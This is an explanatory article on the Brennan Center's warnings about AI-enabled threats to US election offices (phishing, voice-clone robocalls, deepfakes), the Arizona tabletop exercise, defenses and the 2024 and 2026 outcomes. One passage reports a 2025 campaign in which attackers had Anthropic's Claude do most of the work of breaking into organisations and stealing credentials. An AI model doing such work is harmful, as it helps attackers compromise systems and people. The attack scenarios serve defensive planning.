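# The Brennan Center's warnings about AI threats to US election offices, and what happened in 2024

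## What the Brennan Center published and what it predicted

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Between June 2023 and May 2024, its staff and outside co-authors published a series of warnings about what generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request) could do to the 2024 US elections. Much of this writing concerned election offices, the state, county or municipal bodies that register voters, run polling places and count ballots. The writers expected AI to make it easier to trick election workers, overwhelm them with calls and paperwork, impersonate them and deceive voters in their name.

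The Brennan Center's *About Us* page describes the Center as a nonpartisan think tank, an advocacy group that fights in court and works on legislation, and a communications hub. Most of the threats in its AI papers lead to a request for money, a rule or a bill. An organization that wants a law passed has little to lose by predicting too many attacks, though that is no reason to dismiss the predictions. Lawrence Norden, who leads the Center's elections work, wrote or co-wrote three of the five publications discussed here. He was also lead author of a 2006 book on the security of electronic voting, according to *Lawrence Norden*, an author profile on Just Security.

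### Why election offices are exposed

Under the Constitution, states and local governments run American elections, as Norden explained to Justin Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). Congress can set minimum standards for federal elections, supply money and offer voluntary help. In 2023 much of that help came from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which assisted election offices with security. Offices also shared warnings of attacks through the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC).

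Thousands of separate offices run US elections, and most of them are tiny. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) puts the number of local election officials at nearly 10,000, roughly in line with the 8,760 whom the Center's researchers invited to its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026). Nearly half of all offices had at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third had none. *Workload and Staffing*, from the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC), gives a somewhat lower share of one-person offices, 34 percent, but it also shows that most offices are small. More than four-fifths have five or fewer staff members, while 84 percent of the largest jurisdictions have more than 50.

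A small office seldom has a security specialist and often depends on the county for its computers. In 2023, only one in four election websites used a .gov domain, which only verified US government bodies can register. A voter looking at a .com or .org address therefore had no quick way to tell the county's site from a copy.

Most election officials also appear in public to explain procedures and early results, which gives impersonators material to work with. A few minutes of video, or even a few seconds of speech, can be enough for a deepfake (a realistic but false image, recording or video of a person or event) or a voice clone (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person). When a false video of Senator Elizabeth Warren went viral in March 2023, she had a press operation and a large following to help her respond, which a county clerk with no support staff does not have.

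### Five publications in eleven months

The series began in June 2023 with *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, an analysis of disinformation by Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center's Democracy Program and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa. *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* argued that 2024 would differ from earlier campaigns because almost anyone could now synthesize a voice, a photograph or a plausible conversation. It said that an effort similar to Russia's 2016 influence operation, which employed hundreds of people on a monthly budget of more than a million dollars, would now take a fraction of the staff. It also noted that the same falsehoods recur from one election to the next, so AI models' training data contains many of them. It mentioned election offices mostly in passing and promised further pieces on security, voter suppression and election administration.

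Norden and Gowri Ramachandran made the offices their subject on October 5, 2023, in the brief on election security. They interviewed officials and security experts and worked through four kinds of attack:

- phishing, meaning messages that pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or get the reader to install malware;
- more capable malware;
- impersonation of officials and their websites;
- floods of open records requests, which are demands for government documents under a freedom of information law that the office must answer.

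The brief opened *AI and Democracy*, an essay series the Center produced with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the Brennan Center's press release, *Technology and Elections Experts on AI’s Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023), the two centers described the series as a look at how generative AI could help democracy as well as harm it. Norden and Ramachandran therefore also discussed defenses, such as email filters that learn to separate phishing attempts from legitimate mail.

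A month later Norden took the argument to Congress. Norden's *AI Insight Forum* (2023) is a written statement, dated November 8, for one of the sessions on AI that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened with three colleagues. It lists requests on the information voters receive, election administration, election security, voter suppression and public participation in policymaking. Norden asked for labels on misleading AI content in paid political advertising, federal standards for the AI that election offices use, and more security advisers at CISA. Norden also asked for a federal deceptive practices law, which would ban knowingly spreading falsehoods about when, where or how to vote in order to stop people voting.

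*Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, a Brennan Center brief by Panditharatne, appeared on April 16, 2024, three months after a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to sit out their primary. Panditharatne placed AI in a long American history of vote suppression that includes lies about voting and voter challenges, which are formal claims that a registered voter is not eligible. Most states let private individuals file these challenges, and activists were by then preparing them with a data-matching tool called EagleAI. Much of the brief proposes legislation, ending with a call to pass the Freedom to Vote Act, a broad voting rights bill that does not directly address AI.

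The last publication, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024), addressed a different audience, the people who would have to deal with an attack. Two of its four authors had run elections themselves, Noah Praetz in Cook County, Illinois, and Elizabeth Howard as deputy commissioner of Virginia's elections department. David Evan Harris had been a research manager at Facebook. The Center published the scenario planner on May 8, 2024, with the Institute for the Future, a forecasting nonprofit, and the Elections Group, a consultancy. It grew out of a tabletop exercise in Arizona, a rehearsal in which officials work through a simulated emergency, and it opens with seven steps an office could take immediately.

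Harris and colleagues sorted nine hypothetical scenarios into three methods of attack.

**Misleading the public.** A deepfake shows an election official giving wrong instructions on how to vote. Wrong drop box locations spread through a large WhatsApp group. A post in the election office's name warns that immigration agents may detain people near the polls. A copy of the county website shows false results.

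In two of the Brennan Center's scenarios, attackers trick election workers. In one, they send staff an email in the name of the secretary of state's office, asking them to set up their logins, and capture their passwords. This is spear-phishing, which is phishing tailored to one target. In the other, they use a cloned voice to leave poll workers a message that a court has ordered them to stay open an extra hour.

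The Brennan Center warned that AI could be used to harass election workers. AI callers using names from the voter rolls could tie up phone lines with ordinary questions. Social media posts could summon armed protesters to a polling place. Offices could also receive records requests in bulk, each worded a little differently and each needing its own reply.

Harassment can disrupt an office without deceiving anyone for long. Staff may well suspect that a caller is a machine, as they do in the planner's phone scenario, but an office with one employee still loses a morning of work.

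### An amplifier of old threats

The idea that AI makes existing threats worse appears in all five publications. The Brennan Center's newsletter announcing the June analysis described AI-fueled disinformation as "magnifying existing threats." Ron Rivest, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Norden and Ramachandran that generative AI "is really an amplifier." Norden conceded to the senators that "the threats may not be new," and Harris and colleagues wrote that most of them were "not entirely novel." For most of their scenarios, they could cite a precedent that did not involve generative AI. In 2016, for example, fake pictures of immigration officers arresting voters went viral, and Russian operatives used Facebook accounts to organize more than 60 protests in the United States.

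According to the Brennan Center, AI makes attacks easier to carry out and improves the material used in them. A language model can write a phishing email without the spelling mistakes that used to give such emails away, and it can write a thousand different versions almost as easily as one. When activists pasted one records request into emails to many counties, a state official could draft one reply for all of them. One reply no longer works when the requests differ in wording and subject. Describing AI as an amplifier of existing threats therefore slightly understates the Brennan Center's case, because some of the cues and shortcuts that offices relied on stop working altogether.

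If the attacks are old, most of the defenses are too, and Norden and Ramachandran concluded that the most important thing election offices could do was redouble practices that experts had urged "for over a decade." These include paper ballots, post-election audits, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. They made an exception for impersonation, for which they thought the remedies were "both more complicated and novel."

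It also makes the thesis hard to test. The text of a phishing email that reached a county clerk in October 2024 will rarely show whether a language model wrote it. The argument further assumes that the cost of producing material was what held attackers back. Cheaper production helps less where the obstacle was reaching voters or changing their minds. Panditharatne partly granted this, writing that nobody should expect AI to "magically transform disinformation's persuasiveness" when partisanship and motivated reasoning shape so much of what people believe, but replied that a small effect multiplied across millions of voters could still matter.

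### What the authors committed themselves to

The publications mix statements of very different strength, and a fair check against the events of 2024 has to keep them apart.

Two of the Brennan Center's predictions were firm. Norden and Ramachandran wrote that the ease of using language models "will result in more phishing emails targeted at election officials and vendors." Panditharatne wrote that attempts like the New Hampshire call were "almost certain to plague future elections." Neither forecast included a number or a date, so both are easy to fulfill. For example, one more robocall with a cloned voice, in any later election, would largely fulfill Panditharatne's.

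The evidence behind the phishing forecast was thin. Norden and Ramachandran cited the security company Zscaler, which had reported a 47 percent rise in phishing across the country in 2022 and named AI as a major cause. But OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, so widely available chatbots can explain little of the rise. Seven months later, the planner, which Norden also co-wrote, softened the forecast to say only that 2024 "may see even more such attacks." Both texts took a middle position on copycat election websites, predicting that such attacks would "probably escalate."

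A larger group of claims describes what could happen. Norden told the senators that antagonists "could use image and video-generated AI to fabricate disasters at polling places." Panditharatne listed fake emergencies at vote centers among the "worst-case scenarios" for 2024, and added that it "remains unclear" how much AI would change vote suppression in that general election. This group also includes the warnings about a flood of individually worded records requests and about chatbots that adjust their arguments to each voter. One quiet election cannot refute such claims, but it can show whether anyone tried these tactics and help in judging how much time a small office should have spent preparing for them.

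The security experts whom Norden and Ramachandran interviewed also offered reassurance, saying that election offices "can effectively counter AI-related cybersecurity risks leading up to the 2024 elections." They reasoned that these risks mirror the ones experts had warned about for two decades, and that many of the safeguards were already in place. The Center estimated that 93 percent of voters in 2022 cast their votes on paper, which gives officials a record to check a compromised count against, although eight states still required no audit after the election. The reassurance covered only cybersecurity up to 2024. Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation called the net outcome of the longer contest between attackers and defenders "wildly uncertain," and Norden and Ramachandran described AI's ability to imitate trusted sources as a "major and immediate threat." By the following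 May, Norden was more optimistic. In the Brennan Center's press release for the planner, *Experts Create AI Scenario Planner to Prepare Election Officials for 2024 Elections* (2024), Norden spoke of "considerable hype" and said that officials "already have much of the knowledge and technology they need."

The Center's predictions were restrained compared with the loudest of the period. The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay collected some of those louder predictions in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, including a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon." But the Center's language was often less restrained than its forecasts. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa called AI tools trained on old election falsehoods "a potential ticking time bomb," and the Center's publications repeatedly use the verb "supercharge."

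### The objection from Ramsey County

At the start of the series, David Triplett, the elections manager for Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered whether all the talk about AI's power was "fueling even more paranoia and confusion about the trustworthiness of elections." Voters who hear often enough that machines can fake anything may conclude that someone has faked the result, even if no deepfake has circulated.

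Norden and Ramachandran quoted the remark near the top of their brief and considered such worries valid, given the baseless claims of AI-driven election rigging already in circulation. They added later that publicity about AI crimes would wear down public confidence. In response, they tried to be specific about what AI does and does not change, and paired each threat with a safeguard. They also wanted federal agencies and election officials to tell the public how secure the system is and to rebut familiar falsehoods before they spread.

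This has some merit, because officials cannot prepare for an attack that nobody describes to them, and Panditharatne later cited evidence that messages about election safeguards raise confidence among voters of both parties. But the June analysis already contained a stronger argument for Triplett's position than the one in the quotation. In it, Panditharatne and Giansiracusa described the "liar's dividend," the benefit that people get from the existence of convincing fakes when they want to deny something true. Their example was Gabon, where opponents of the government dismissed a probably authentic video of the president as a forgery. Even an accurate public warning that fakes are about to become cheap and convincing adds to that dividend. The evidence on safeguard messages does not settle whether readers who are told both that fakes are coming and that the count is sound will trust the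 count more or less.

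## The Arizona exercise and attacks on election staff

Triplett worried about how voters would interpret the warnings. On December 15 and 16, 2023, the office of Arizona Secretary of State Adrian Fontes tested them with the people who run elections, in a tabletop exercise held with the Brennan Center, the Elections Group and the Institute for the Future. Harris and colleagues described the exercise as the first of its kind.

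Fourteen of the state's 15 counties sent people, including election officials, IT staff, law enforcement and emergency managers. CISA and the National Guard also took part. Most participants sat in ten teams of eight to ten people, each with its own table and a fictional county name. The secretary of state's staff, law enforcement and vendors had separate teams.

Each team started with a budget for purchases such as anti-phishing training, backup phone and internet connections, and multifactor authentication. The organizers deliberately set the budgets too low to cover everything, then adjusted the attacks to what each team had bought. A team that paid for anti-phishing training, for example, never faced the phishing attack. This was a good way to get officials arguing about priorities, since real counties have to make the same kind of choice. But it made the training look more effective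 than it is, because people who have taken a course still click on bad links, only less often.

The attacks included emails and texts that appeared to come from the state's election security office, a clone of a state official's voice, and fake photographs of an election official involved in a crime. The organizers made all of this with free or cheap tools that need no special skill. Most participants learned only at the end of the second day that AI had produced the material, but they had grown suspicious long before. By day two, many were asking callers for credentials and using group chats they had set up with the secretary of state's office and law enforcement to check what they heard. One participant called the chaos "disorienting at first but easier to deal with by the second day."

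Harris and colleagues did not report how many teams fell for each trick, and people in an exercise expect tricks in a way that clerks on an ordinary workday do not. Still, the participants' response is encouraging. They thought to check through a second channel without knowing that AI was involved, and that habit works just as well against a human impostor.

### A login email and a voicemail

The planner turns two of the Arizona attacks into scenarios for offices elsewhere.

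In the email attack, the attacker first gathers stolen databases and staff members' social media posts, then uses a language model to write messages with local phrasing and details an outsider shouldn't know. Posing as the secretary of state's office or the Department of Homeland Security, the attacker asks the clerk to set up two-factor authentication for the state election system. The clerk follows a link to a copy of a login page and enters a username and password, which the attacker can then use. The pretext is clever because security advisers have spent years telling clerks to turn on two-factor authentication.

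Harris and colleagues advised staff not to follow the instructions in a suspicious message and to report it to the state election office and its IT staff. Anyone who has already clicked should tell IT at once. If the office uses multifactor authentication, the stolen password alone won't open the account, but a fake page can also capture the code and relay it within seconds. A physical security key offers better protection because it won't work on a site with the wrong address.

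Russian military intelligence did something similar in 2016 without a language model. Its hackers attacked an election vendor, created email addresses that looked like the vendor's, and sent malware to 122 local officials, according to the Brennan Center's 2023 brief. The hackers breached two county election departments. They accessed voter files in Washington County, Florida, but investigators found no sign that they had altered the files or affected the count.

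The voicemail attack needs a recording of an election official, perhaps from a television interview or a council meeting. The attacker clones the voice and leaves poll workers a message saying that a court has ordered the polls to stay open an extra hour. The message is believable because judges sometimes extend voting hours, and poll workers can't question the caller on a voicemail. If some polling places obeyed and others closed on time, voters would get conflicting information and the losing side could cite a real irregularity.

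The planner's main remedy is to give staff and polling place captains a phone number in advance, which they call whenever they get an unusual or urgent request. Workers then don't have to judge whether a voice is real, so the quality of the clone doesn't matter. Harris and colleagues also suggested code words agreed in person, a passphrase that changes regularly, and questions only a colleague could answer. Their suggestion to ask a video caller to raise a hand is weaker, since it works only as long as fakes handle movement badly.

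### The evidence offered in 2023

Both scenarios are plausible, but the 2023 brief had little evidence that AI was already driving such attacks. Its main statistic was Zscaler's figure for 2022, which covers a period mostly before ChatGPT's release and comes from a company that sells protection against the attacks it counts. Phishing emails in Arizona rose 291 percent before the state's 2022 primary, months before ChatGPT came out. Phishing can evidently surge around an election without chatbots, which makes Zscaler's figure look even weaker as evidence.

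A figure from another security company, Darktrace, fits the timing better. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The ASD AI elections Security Handbook* (2024) cites Darktrace's finding that "novel social engineering" attacks rose 135 percent between January and February 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The figure covers one month's change, and the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots wrote the messages.

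On voice cloning, the brief cited the Federal Trade Commission, which received more than 36,000 reports in 2022 of scammers posing as friends or relatives. The 15 percent that took place by phone, about 5,400 calls, cost victims over $11 million, or roughly $2,000 per call. But the commission counted impersonations of every kind, and a caller can pose as a relative without cloning a voice.

The brief's evidence on malware was more of a demonstration. WormGPT, a chatbot sold for about $70 a month, was marketed for malicious code and phishing. A researcher at the security company HYAS built BlackMamba, a test program that recorded keystrokes, used ChatGPT to pick out the valuable ones, and used AI to rewrite its code each time it ran. Some of the experts whom Norden and Ramachandran consulted didn't think BlackMamba was particularly dangerous for elections. They all expected AI to change how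 people write software, though, and several expected it to improve defenses as well.

Microsoft reported in February 2024 that Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian hackers were using OpenAI's language models in their operations. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers tried to break into about thirty large companies and government agencies and sometimes succeeded. Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including searching for vulnerabilities and stealing credentials. These reports support the direction of the 2023 forecast much better than Zscaler's figure does, although they don't show how often attackers target election offices.

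### What each safeguard blocks

The planner's seven steps are to:

- learn what AI can do;
- take control of the office's websites and social media accounts;
- prepare rapid-response communications;
- adopt cyber and physical security practices;
- get to know local media and other partners;
- write down whom to alert in an attack;
- line up a lawyer.

Most of these limit the damage after an attack has begun. For instance, Harris and colleagues wanted offices to practice until they could post a correction on their website and every social media account in under 30 minutes. Most measures that keep attackers out are in the security step, which also covers software updates, password managers and staff training.

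The best-known safeguards protect against quite different things:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back number | Fake orders by phone, voicemail or email | No national figure |
| Multifactor authentication | Logins with only a stolen password | Not universal in 2023 |
| .gov address | Copycat sites, if visitors check the address | One in four election offices in 2023 |
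| Paper ballots | Loss of the record of votes when software fails or someone tampers with it | 93 percent of voters in 2022 |
| Post-election audits | A wrong machine count that nobody notices | 42 states in 2022 |

Paper records protect a vote count only if someone checks them. Of the 42 states that required an audit, 33 required workers to check a sample of ballots by hand. Only five required risk-limiting audits, which use statistics to decide how many ballots officials must examine to confirm the winner.

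Registering a .gov address is free for verified election offices, and Ohio's secretary of state had already required local offices to switch in 2019. Many other addresses could be mistaken for an election office's. According to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026), the security company Check Point counted about 1,300 new web addresses containing "election" in January 2026 and 2,957 containing "vote." Many may be harmless, but voters can't easily tell which ones.

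Small offices also need someone to tell them what help exists. In an April 2023 survey by the Center, only 29 percent of local officials knew that CISA offered vulnerability scans.

### What security advisers would cost

Several states employ "cyber navigators," specialists who visit local offices, look for weaknesses and help fix them. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) used Illinois to estimate what a national program would cost. Illinois spends about $1.1 million a year on ten experts for 102 counties, or $110,000 per expert. At the same ratio, the country's 3,143 counties and county equivalents would need 308 experts, costing about $34 million a year.

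This is probably too low, because in some states cities and townships run elections. If each adviser covered about ten of the nearly 10,000 local officials, the advisers would cost over $100 million. A township clerk needs less help than a large county's election office, so a realistic figure may be in between.

Even the lower figure is large compared with the funding states were getting. Congress provided $805 million for election security in one four-year period but only a quarter of that in the four years before the 2024 election, or about $50 million a year nationwide. Advisers alone would have used up two-thirds of that. Replacing outdated voting equipment would add more than $200 million to the cost.

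### What is known about 2024

Panditharatne and colleagues concluded in February 2025 that "the worst-case scenarios did not come to pass." They listed the main ways people had used AI during the election, from fake news sites run by foreign governments to campaign deepfakes. The list does not include phishing of election staff, a break-in at an election office or a cloned voice giving orders to poll workers. They added that some uses might come to light only months or years later.

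That caution matters more for phishing than for voice cloning. A fake court order is exposed as soon as someone calls the office, and the voicemail remains as evidence. If many poll workers had received such calls, some would probably have reported them, so the lack of reports suggests that the calls were rare. But the victim of a successful phishing email may never notice the attack, and neither the email nor any malicious code it carries is likely to show whether AI wrote it.

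The companies that run AI models can learn more about how attackers use them, because they can see users' requests. Panditharatne and colleagues reported that, according to US intelligence agencies and technology companies, Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese operations were testing language models for reconnaissance, translation and phishing. But a company can't monitor how an attacker uses a downloaded model, and it can't tell which emails a hacking group sent to a county clerk just from knowing that the group uses AI.

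The best-documented attack on polling places in 2024 was a series of bomb threats, which required no AI. In *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026), prepared for House Democrats, Norden counted more than 200 threats on and after Election Day that appeared to come from abroad. He also described the help election offices received from CISA, which checked local jurisdictions' cybersecurity more than 700 times and their physical security more than 1,300 times in 2023 and 2024. A year with few successful attacks may therefore mean either that few attackers tried or that the defenses worked.

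### The loss of federal support

The Trump administration began taking that help away in early 2025. CISA cut its election services, and the experts who had run them in 2024 lost their jobs or went on leave. The Department of Homeland Security stopped funding EI-ISAC, whose monitoring had let an office in one state learn what attackers were doing in another. These cuts made it harder to protect offices and to notice any pattern of AI-assisted attacks.

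The Spokesman-Review reported in late 2025 that EI-ISAC, a once-free information-sharing service for election offices, had become part of a larger paid membership, and that smaller and poorer jurisdictions were likely to suffer most. By April 2026, at least 13 states had bought memberships covering all their government bodies, according to Norden.

The cuts reduced Arizona's trust in CISA, which had joined the state's exercise in 2023. In June 2025, hackers broke into Arizona's online candidate portal and replaced candidates' photos with pictures of the late Iranian leader Ruhollah Khomeini. Fontes brought in state officials immediately but delayed telling CISA, explaining that his office had "lost confidence" in the agency's ability to work with it in good faith.

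In January and February, 834 local officials answered the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). Three-quarters said their state or local government had given them no additional resources to address the federal cuts, and only 6 percent said state and local help had fully made up for the cuts. Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited took part. The Center weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, but that can't fully correct the results if unhappy officials were more likely to respond. Even so, that alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

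State officials were more optimistic. Hendrix's impression from a panel of state election administrators in the summer of 2026 was that they thought states had recovered and were ready for the midterms. The two accounts are compatible, since a state can strengthen its own systems while a town clerk receives none of the money. Norden told Hendrix that many officials would now refuse federal help even if it returned.

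Some federal support did return, but late. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026) reported on a security plan that CISA released in late September. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Arizona still intended to accept federal help on Election Day. But on the eve of the vote, the New York Times expected CISA to be "largely absent," as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Two years earlier, the agency had run a war room to exchange information with state and local officials.

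### Claude Mythos and the 2026 midterms

While offices were losing this support, AI got much better at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find vulnerabilities even the best human experts would miss. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to selected technology companies and infrastructure operators so they could fix their own systems first.

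In the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026), Derek Tisler called this a difference "only in degree — not in kind." Tisler pointed out that security experts with access to Mythos thought human researchers could have found the same flaws. By then, most states had adopted recommended protections for their voter registration databases, such as multifactor authentication for all users. Nearly every vote had a paper record, compared with three-quarters of votes in 2016.

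Others were less calm. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, a newsletter post on the same model, warned that officials "must race to patch the gap before November." Tech Policy Press' *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* argued that most of the attention and money had gone to deepfakes and disinformation rather than to the technical weakness of election systems.

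Tisler's argument is strongest for the vote count, because even the best hacking software cannot change paper ballots. It is weaker for registration databases and websites, where safety depends on fixing a flaw before someone exploits it. Tisler accepted that such a model could give amateurs abilities that previously only governments had. That would greatly increase the threat to an office with one employee and no security specialist. Tisler still recommended familiar measures: updating software, using a password manager, turning on multifactor authentication, training staff to recognize phishing, and funding all of this reliably.

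The reported attacks on election systems in the November midterms were limited. Washington State blocked a cyberattack on its online map of ballot drop boxes, according to KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026). *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes what was probably the same incident, reporting failed hacking attempts and five spikes in traffic to a state's drop box locator. Flooding a website with traffic is an old technique that doesn't require AI. In Ohio, a bomb threat briefly forced one polling place to move voting outdoors, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

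In *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, Fifield and Elkind (2026) found that Election Day was mostly routine. Much of the anxiety beforehand was about the federal government, which had threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to the polls and seize voting machines.

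## The New Hampshire robocall and fakes aimed at voters

Voters seldom have a routine for checking a suspicious message, whereas a poll worker who gets a strange order can call the election office. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats there got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message included his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," according to iNFOnews.ca's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Prosecutors later argued that the message implied people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November, which is false.

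The Democratic National Committee hadn't sanctioned the primary, and Biden's supporters were asking voters to write in his name. The call urged voters not to do so. In an April 2024 brief for the Brennan Center, Panditharatne described it as the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting.

### The cases against Steve Kramer

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted that he was behind the call. He had hired a street magician, who said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, Tuquero (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The $1 covered only the recording, and Kramer also needed someone to make it and a way to call thousands of people.

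Kramer had done some work for Representative Dean Phillips, who had also sought the Democratic nomination, but Kramer said he acted alone, according to Fortune (2024). He denied that the call suppressed turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden's margin suggests that the call didn't change the result, but it doesn't show how many people stayed home because of the call.

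New Hampshire brought 26 charges against Kramer, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project. Thirteen were felonies, and voter suppression carried three and a half to seven years in prison. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) separately fined him $6 million in September 2024. In June 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted him on every charge, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. His lawyers had argued that the primary was meaningless because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. Officials said the fine still stood, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025).

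Juries don't explain their verdicts, but Panditharatne had already described two common obstacles in such cases: intent is hard to prove, and the message may be ambiguous. "Save your vote" could be read as a lie about the rules or as bad tactical advice. By contrast, robocalls during Texas's 2020 primary were unambiguous, because they told people that voting would take place a day later than it did.

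### Why a fake county clerk is harder to rebut

Harris and colleagues thought a deepfake of a local election official could be harder to debunk than one of a president. In 2022, a fake video showed Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. A later fake audio clip had Biden threatening war against Texas. Both were debunked quickly, partly because people knew enough about the two presidents to find the words absurd. Few voters know how their county clerk talks, and a false instruction about voting procedures may sound as plausible as a real one.

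The New Hampshire call complicates this a little because it used a very famous voice to make a fairly plausible request. But the voice's fame still helped expose the call. PolitiFact published a fact-check the next day, and a message impersonating a county clerk probably wouldn't have attracted national attention so fast.

For a deepfake of an election official, the planner recommends that the office:

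1. Save screenshots, recordings, links and copies of the files, and confirm that the video is fake before responding.
2. Report every copy to the social media companies, with both links and screenshots in case the links stop working.
3. If the fake is spreading, publish a correction on the office's website, social media accounts and email lists, and contact trusted reporters.
4. Alert the office's attorney, the FBI, EI-ISAC and the state's chief election official.

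Waiting to see whether the fake spreads makes sense, because a correction can introduce a rumor to people who hadn't heard it. But waiting takes time that an office may not have on Election Day. One or two employees may also have to do all of this while running an election, though the planner suggests dividing some of the work with an attorney in advance and asking community groups to help spread the correction.

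### The laws the Center wanted

Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia already had deceptive practices laws when Panditharatne wrote the 2024 brief. A similar federal bill, covering the 60 days before a federal election, went to committee in 2021 and hadn't received a vote by February 2025.

These laws usually require proof that the accused knew a particular claim was false. Someone who builds a chatbot to mislead voters may never see most of what it writes. Panditharatne therefore proposed holding developers liable if they knew their tool's purpose was to produce false claims about voting. The proposal wouldn't affect the maker of an ordinary voice-cloning program that someone else misuses. In 2025, Panditharatne and colleagues also proposed a much broader rule requiring AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to voters.

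The Center also wanted to ban people from knowingly distributing certain fakes within 60 days of an election in order to deter voting. The ban would cover images, audio and video that falsely show:

- damaged or unusable voting machines, ballots or drop boxes;
- emergencies at polling places, or obstacles to getting in;
- election workers preventing people from voting.

The proposed law would apply to fakes made with Photoshop as well as AI. Voters could sue, and state attorneys general would have to publish corrections if election officials hadn't done enough.

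This ban wouldn't have covered the New Hampshire call, because it didn't portray a broken machine, a blocked polling place or an obstructive official. Prosecutors would have needed a deceptive practices law, and the defense could again have argued about what "save your vote" meant.

Robocall rules avoid that problem because they depend on whether the recipient agreed to the call, not on whether the message is true. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" voices under existing law. Callers can still use them with consent, although Tuquero called the ruling a ban. Campaigns often infer consent when a voter gives them a phone number. Political robocalls to landlines generally don't need prior consent, and people over 65 are especially likely to have a landline.

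The Center asked Congress to close the landline gap. It also urged the FCC to finish a rule, proposed in August 2024, that would require callers to disclose that they use AI when they ask for consent. Either change would help with campaigns and companies that follow the rules. It may not stop someone willing to impersonate the president, though clearer rules would make that person easier to fine.

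### State laws and free speech

State legislators moved faster than Congress. By the end of 2024, 20 states had laws restricting AI in some political communications, 15 of which passed that year, according to *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* from R Street, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. Most of the laws require a label on deceptive AI content and set civil penalties. Many deal with damage to candidates' reputations, so they don't address the fakes about voting that most worried the Brennan Center.

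R Street found no documented case of a state enforcing such a law in 2024. The closest case was in Indiana, where Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an ad with an altered image of his opponent's rally. The campaign added the required disclaimer after the ad first aired and faced no penalty.

Some of these laws may also violate the First Amendment. A federal court blocked a California law that would have required a disclaimer on a parody of Vice President Kamala Harris. Panditharatne and colleagues accepted that courts are more willing to allow labeling requirements than bans on political speech, so they proposed labels for most deepfakes and bans only for especially harmful lies, such as false information about how to vote.

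R Street preferred to answer false speech with true speech. Its main example was Taylor Swift, who responded to fake images of her endorsing Donald Trump by endorsing Harris. But R Street made an exception for lies about the voting process. Candidates have good reason to correct lies about themselves, but no campaign will defend a polling place, so officials have to respond. This reasoning is close to the Center's own argument about local officials, although it supports paying for better public communication more clearly than it supports new bans.

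Bode and Groome (2026) reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that the US still had no federal law on AI in elections two weeks after the November 2026 midterms. At a meeting they covered, the political scientist Lia Merivaki advised state and local governments to make their own rules. California had already gone further than labels on political ads. Since August 2026, its AI Transparency Act has required companies to put hidden data in the images their tools generate, so that software can identify those images.

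### False videos in the 2024 general election

The New Hampshire call stood out partly because "it wasn't repeated," Tuquero wrote that December. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. Neither Tuquero's review nor R Street's describes a deepfake of a local election official giving voters false instructions.

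Several of the best-known false videos used actors:

| False claim | How it was made |
|---|---|
| Biden asked New Hampshire Democrats to skip the primary | Voice clone |
| Harris could not become the Democratic nominee | The chatbot Grok got it wrong |
| Harris injured someone in a hit-and-run crash | Staged video |
| An election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroyed ballots | Staged video, though R Street calls it a deepfake |
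| Haitians voted in several Georgia counties | Staged video |

Analysts linked the hit-and-run video to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, which used similar methods in Pennsylvania and Georgia. R Street's mistake about Bucks County is easy to make and shows how people can overestimate the role of AI once they expect to see it. County officials and police quickly exposed the video as fake, which is roughly what the planner recommends for a deepfake.

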